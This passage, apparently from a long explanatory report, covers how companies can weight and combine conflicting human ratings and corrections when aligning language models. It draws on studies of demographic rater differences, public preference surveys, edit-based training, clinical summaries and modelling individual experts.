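| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | B |
| Majority vote on each pair | A |
| Maximal lottery | A |
| Best for the worst-off group | B, since it is nobody's last choice |
| Follow the population's proportions | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Different replies for different users | A for the 60%, B for the 40% |

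### What group membership predicts

To test such rules, researchers needed to know who gave each rating. The DICES dataset (2023) treated disagreement about a chatbot's safety as information instead of noise. PRISM (2024) linked the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their backgrounds.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI, 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The prompts were about gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filtering. People who rated the same reply gave different scores in 85.3% of cases.

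On average, men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers' statistical model estimates odds, so the first figure probably means men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity score. If half of women called a reply toxic, about 45% of men would.

That difference is almost no help in predicting any one person's judgment. Two women picked at random would disagree about the reply half the time, and so would a woman and a man. Agreement about toxicity was also low within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44.

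Supporters of demographic weights can reply that weighting doesn't require predicting individuals. If a sample has too few women, its average will be wrong in a consistent direction, and recruiting more people in the same proportions won't fix it. Opponents can answer that large weights let a few people speak for a group whose members disagree. Adding categories makes this worse, because dividing 100 raters by two genders, three political positions and four ethnic groups would leave about four people in each combination.

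Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on the gap between the groups and the number of raters. In the example where a group makes up 40% of users but 10% of raters, the unweighted result is off by 0.3 times the gap. A 5-point gap causes an error of only 1.5 points, much less than the uncertainty that weighting adds. For percentages near 50, weighting 100 raters reduces the expected squared error only if the groups differ by more than about 17 points. With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the threshold is about 5 points. A company should therefore measure the gap on its own questions before it weights anyone. If demographic categories explain little, it can group people by how they judge, as Community Notes does.

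The effects on trained models were modest too. Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings, with equal amounts of data. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'.

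GPT-4o-mini scored the results. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores may reflect some groups' idea of emotional awareness more than others'. Black participants had found the original replies more emotionally aware than White participants had, so their ratings may have changed the models less. The study doesn't show which model Black users would prefer.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used:

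| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's score for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data explains part of the pattern, since keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply, and raters agreed fully on only about 260 of the 1,761 replies. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both used one score per reply. Averaging a 2 and a 5 still reflects the objection, which a majority vote can erase.

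Keeping only examples that evaluators agree on can work for general instructions, which often have replies that nearly everyone would call good. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), 1,871 examples that passed an agreement test among several AI evaluators improved Mistral-7B on such instructions, though results for a Llama model were mixed. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric could make AI judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

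### OpenAI's public surveys

In its work on collective alignment, which gathers public views on how models should behave, OpenAI has mostly looked for what people share. In the 2025 survey, participants from 19 countries ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A model also ranked the replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI based its changes to the Model Spec on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It also raised the possibility of several default behaviours, each reflecting a different set of values.

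*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to study why people preferred one reply to another. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The researchers published a full set of about 15,000 criteria, some of them contradictory, for 986 prompts, and a core set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the core set omits both some participants' request for Islamic context and others' request for no religious commentary.

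To score a reply against the full set, the researchers add up a value for each criterion it meets:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root limits how much the number of raters matters. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it counts for 10, only twice as much as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 5. But averaging hides conflict. If eight people rate a criterion 8 and eight rate it -8, it counts for 0, the same as a criterion nobody cares about.

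Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of them new, who ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring reply won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, and the full and core sets did almost equally well. A score can therefore predict the group's preference fairly well but often be wrong about the person who receives the reply. The researchers say no single way of combining such preferences is correct, and suggest reporting results for subgroups or under different weights.

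### When experts have incompatible outlooks

The same choices arise when experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about replies to people in distress. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person willing to seek help, and one wanted the assistant to say clearly that it is an AI. Suppose the first would give a suicidal user a crisis number in the opening sentence, while the second would wait several messages so the user doesn't feel dismissed. A model trained on their average might give the number in the third message, which the first would consider too late and the second too early.

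Population weights would not settle this, because even if a survey found that 60% of psychiatrists share the first outlook, the second could still be sound. Choosing a jury of psychiatrists would mostly mean choosing an outlook. Letting users choose might work for someone who wants help with habits, but it is a poor way to decide how to respond to a person in crisis.

Asking each psychiatrist which replies are acceptable would be more useful than asking which is best. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three raters judged replies to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts at least two raters accepted more than one reply. Two out of three is too low a standard for a message about suicide, so the company should look for replies that all three psychiatrists accept. A reply that opens warmly, says it comes from an AI and gives the crisis number at once might qualify, even if none of them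 would have written it that way.

If no reply is acceptable to all the psychiatrists, the company should have the clinician responsible for the service choose one outlook and apply it throughout. That clinician can then explain and defend a consistent approach.

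## Training a model on weighted judgements and corrections

Once a company has decided which raters' judgement to follow, it can train a model on their corrections in four main ways. The model can learn to write the correction, to prefer it to the draft, or to predict the scores a rater gave the text before and after editing. The company can also train a separate model to edit drafts.

| Form | Keeps | Loses | Loss for one correction |
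|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The whole corrected text | What the rater changed | -w × log p(correction) |
| Pair | Which version is better | How much better it is, and whether it is good | -w × log P(correction beats draft) |
| Scores | The size of the improvement | Which words caused it | w × (predicted score - rater's score)², for each version |
| Editing model | The draft and every change to it | Speed, since someone must first produce a draft | -w × log p(correction, given the draft) |

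The loss is the number that training minimizes, and w is the rater weight. For pairs, P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) write the losses for imitation and pairs as averages over examples, so a company can weight raters by multiplying each example's term by w. Doubling w has the same effect as including the correction twice. RGPO instead weights each comparison by how much reliable raters agree on it.

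The effect of a rater's weight depends on whether the model is trained on corrections, scores or pairs. If Okafor has a weight of 3 and Lind a weight of 1, a model that imitates their conflicting advice on ramipril learns to write Okafor's version 75% of the time and Lind's 25%. If Okafor scores a letter 4 and Lind scores it 8, the best prediction is the weighted average, 5. Pairing each correction with the draft would teach the model that both versions are better than the draft, but not which of the two is better.

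If all raters have equal weights, those who supply more corrections have more influence. A rater who supplies 600 of 1,000 corrections has 60% of the influence, so the company may want to divide each rater's weight by the number of her corrections. It should also base the weights on how often readers prefer a rater's corrections in blind comparisons, because a pharmacist who catches every planted error may still write clumsy replacements.

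### Why a small edit is more informative

Suppose a draft reads, "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, then wait two hours before taking more." A pharmacist changes "two hours" to "at least four hours". Another ignores the draft and writes, "Paracetamol is fine for most adults. Leave four hours between doses, and ask a pharmacist if you take anything else."

A model's log probability for a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. When DPO compares the draft with the small edit, the words before "two hours" contribute equally to both sums and cancel out. The remaining difference comes from the changed words and, usually to a lesser extent, from the words after them. When DPO compares the draft with the fresh answer, almost nothing cancels. Training could then reduce the loss by making the model more reassuring or readier to mention pharmacists, without teaching it anything about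 the interval between doses.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues used 32,000 prompts to compare training on revised answers with training on newly written ones. GPT-4-turbo either made small revisions to answers from the much weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct or wrote its own answers, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer GPT-4-turbo's version. Training on the revisions raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, by up to 7.65 percentage points. Training on the new answers lowered the score with all four methods of training on pairs. The difference was smaller on a later set of questions, where revisions raised the score by up to 5.95 points and new answers by up to 2.25.

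The 7.65-point gain came from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, and the average gain was 2.93 points. The result also depended on a method that explicitly makes the revision more likely and the draft less likely. Ordinary DPO, which controls only the gap between them, gained at most 0.55 points on the same questions.

An edit can also be too small for a model to learn from. *AIR* (2025) found that pairs whose quality scores differed by 2 or 3 points trained models better than pairs with smaller or larger gaps. The best pairs are therefore probably close in wording but clearly different in quality, as in the paracetamol edit.

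### Choosing between imitation and pairs

A small edit may leave other faults in place, and a model that imitates the edited text will learn those too. Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model playing the user, which edited summaries and emails to meet either all of its preferences or only some of them. The table shows how much a user with all of the preferences still had to edit after training, relative to the length of the reply.

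| Training | Summaries: full edits | Summaries: partial edits | Emails: full edits | Emails: partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating partial edits hardly improved the summaries. Combining the two losses worked best for summaries but not for emails, so a company has to test the combination on its own task. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used human corrections of machine translations and got their best results by training the model first to imitate the corrections and then on pairs.

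Both methods can fail when the corrections are old. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tried to use translators' corrections of an earlier system's English-to-Hindi output to improve a newer model that was already better in most respects. The corrections still resembled the old drafts, with 55% closer to the old system's wording and 24% closer to the new model's. Imitation raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by just 1.8 percentage points, and DPO made no measurable difference.

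One method trains the model to make both the old draft and its correction less likely, the draft more so, while keeping the model close to its own translations. It raised the pass rate by 14.9 points according to an AI judge and by 13.8 according to professional translators, although accuracy alone fell somewhat. Before reusing old corrections, a company should have readers compare them with the new model's drafts without knowing which is which. Weighting the raters doesn't remove the need for this check, because even the best translator's corrections go out of date.

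### Whose taste a writing model learns

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited, and kept another 282 for validation and testing. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Some models learned from pairs of original and edited paragraphs, some from the scores, and some from both. The best model used both and reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements from five datasets, compared with 73% for scores alone and 68% for pairs alone.

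The 74% accuracy is an average across the five datasets, each weighted equally. If every judgement counted equally, accuracy would be about 70%. The AI detector Pangram scored 65% on the same benchmark, so a model can do fairly well partly by recognising AI text. The reward model was almost perfect on one dataset that Pangram also solved, but scored 51%, about chance, on judgements by crowd workers.

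Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained editing models to find weak phrases, rewrite them and put the new phrases into the text. For each of 100 drafts, an editing model produced 20 edited versions and the reward model chose one. Nine experienced writers, each judging only some of the sets, ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the reward model's choice. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so choosing among the edits helped more than editing alone.

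The writers preferred the text that the reward model scored higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time. A company could therefore use the model to reject clearly weaker versions and leave close comparisons to people.

This agreement is partly within one profession, since students from MFA programmes made the edits and the nine judges came from the mailing lists of such programmes. The model's poor accuracy on crowd judgements may reflect different tastes, though those judgements were also noisier and covered other kinds of text. Changing the editors' weights would only shift influence among people with similar training, so a company that wants to please other readers has to recruit some of them.

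### HelpSteer3 and the habit of copying

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 used a much larger group of more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries. Three to five people commented on each reply. The editors saw only the three comments that agreed most about the reply's helpfulness, and they produced 14,461 edited replies for training. This procedure removes some careless comments, but it can also remove a comment from a lone expert who notices a real problem.

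Wang and colleagues first trained an editing model to imitate human corrections. It returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. Human editors keep most of a draft, so a model can predict most words in their corrections by copying the draft.

To stop this, the researchers trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both the unchanged draft and edits in which a person had ignored the feedback and followed their own opinion. Reinforcement learning with this reward model eliminated the copying.

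Using the feedback and editing models together raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 74.8. The stronger Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct improved only from 85.0 to 87.0. In a small test of a version that used more compute, people judged 16 replies better than the Nemotron model's own, 7 worse and 21 about the same. If neither set of replies were better overall, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time.

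### Clinical edits and harmful examples

A correction based on information the model never receives, such as a test result the physician heard by telephone, can teach the model to invent plausible results.

Jeong and colleagues based their list of faults partly on real clinicians' edits but simulated the edits used for training. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public set of patient records. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written.

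Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the records. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the factual accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to the records. Filtering individual edits preserves useful corrections that would be lost by discarding every note with an unsupported addition.

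Raters may also find harmful examples in data that a company has already collected. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) found that correcting these examples worked better than deleting them. He trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chats. This produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful example makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

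| Bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the corrections, so the study doesn't show how well human corrections would work. The results are averaged over three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of correcting a quarter of the answers is 1.5 to 13.2 percentage points.

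Part of that advantage comes from having more good data. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers leaves a dataset that is 43% bad answers, while correcting them reduces that share to 37.5%. When Epifano deleted the same answers and added an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction. A company that can't correct a harmful example should therefore consider adding a good one on the same subject.

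### Modelling individual experts

A company could also train a model to judge as one particular expert would. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on six qualities. They compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B predict each expert's exact scores. Averaged over the nine experts, the results were:

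| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% |
| Instructions with a few of the expert's scores | 27% |
| Direct editing of the model's parameters, using the expert's background | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% |

Results varied widely between experts. For one expert, accuracy rose from 9% with instructions alone to 46% with fine-tuning, while for another it stayed near 34%.

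Adding the experts' written criteria to the parameter-editing method lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and lowered the average across all nine by 3 points. When their explanations of example scores were added too, accuracy was 5 points lower than with background alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is hard to put into words. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may also have been rationalising. The researchers tested only one small model and one editing method, and a stronger model might make better use of the descriptions.

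When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This makes the fine-tuned models' 33% look less poor, although the repeat test may have been very small, since its percentages would fit as few as eight scores. Before training a model of an expert, a company should measure how often she repeats her own scores. It should also test whether her written criteria improve predictions on new cases before adding them to the training data.

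### Checking what the model has learned

A model can satisfy its editors by learning their habits, such as a fondness for short sentences, without becoming more useful. To check for this, the company can train on most editors' corrections, then have the remaining editors and intended readers with a different background compare the old and new models' outputs blind. If only the editors prefer the new outputs, the model has probably learned their taste. Similarity to the corrections is a poor test. In the Hindi study, imitation raised BLEU, a measure of shared wording, by 8.4 points but barely raised the pass rate.

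A model can also learn to apply an edit meant for one reader to everyone. A physician may delete an explanation of "hypertension" because the patient is a nurse, and a model trained on such edits may stop explaining the word to other patients. Software can't yet reliably identify these edits. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify edits as either general improvements to notes or reflections of local or personal preferences, and it agreed with nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25.

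Editors should therefore record any fact about the reader that prompted a change, and the company should include that fact in the training prompt. It can then test the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in that fact, to check that the model leaves out the explanation for the nurse and keeps it for everyone else.

Unedited text may still contain errors that an editor missed or decided weren't worth fixing. Misra and colleagues score a reply by how much the user edits it, so a reply that nobody edits scores zero, the best possible result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and editors fix 60 and leave the rest alone. Of the 940 untouched drafts, 40 still contain an error, and a model trained to imitate them would learn from those errors. Training on pairs of original and edited drafts avoids this for wholly untouched drafts, because the two versions are identical and neither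 can be preferred.

The company can ask experts with more time to check a random sample of the drafts that editors left unchanged against the source material. It can also plant errors in other drafts to see how many the editors fix, but it should keep those errors out of the training data. If editors mark passages as checked, doubtful or unread, the company can use only the checked ones as examples of good writing.
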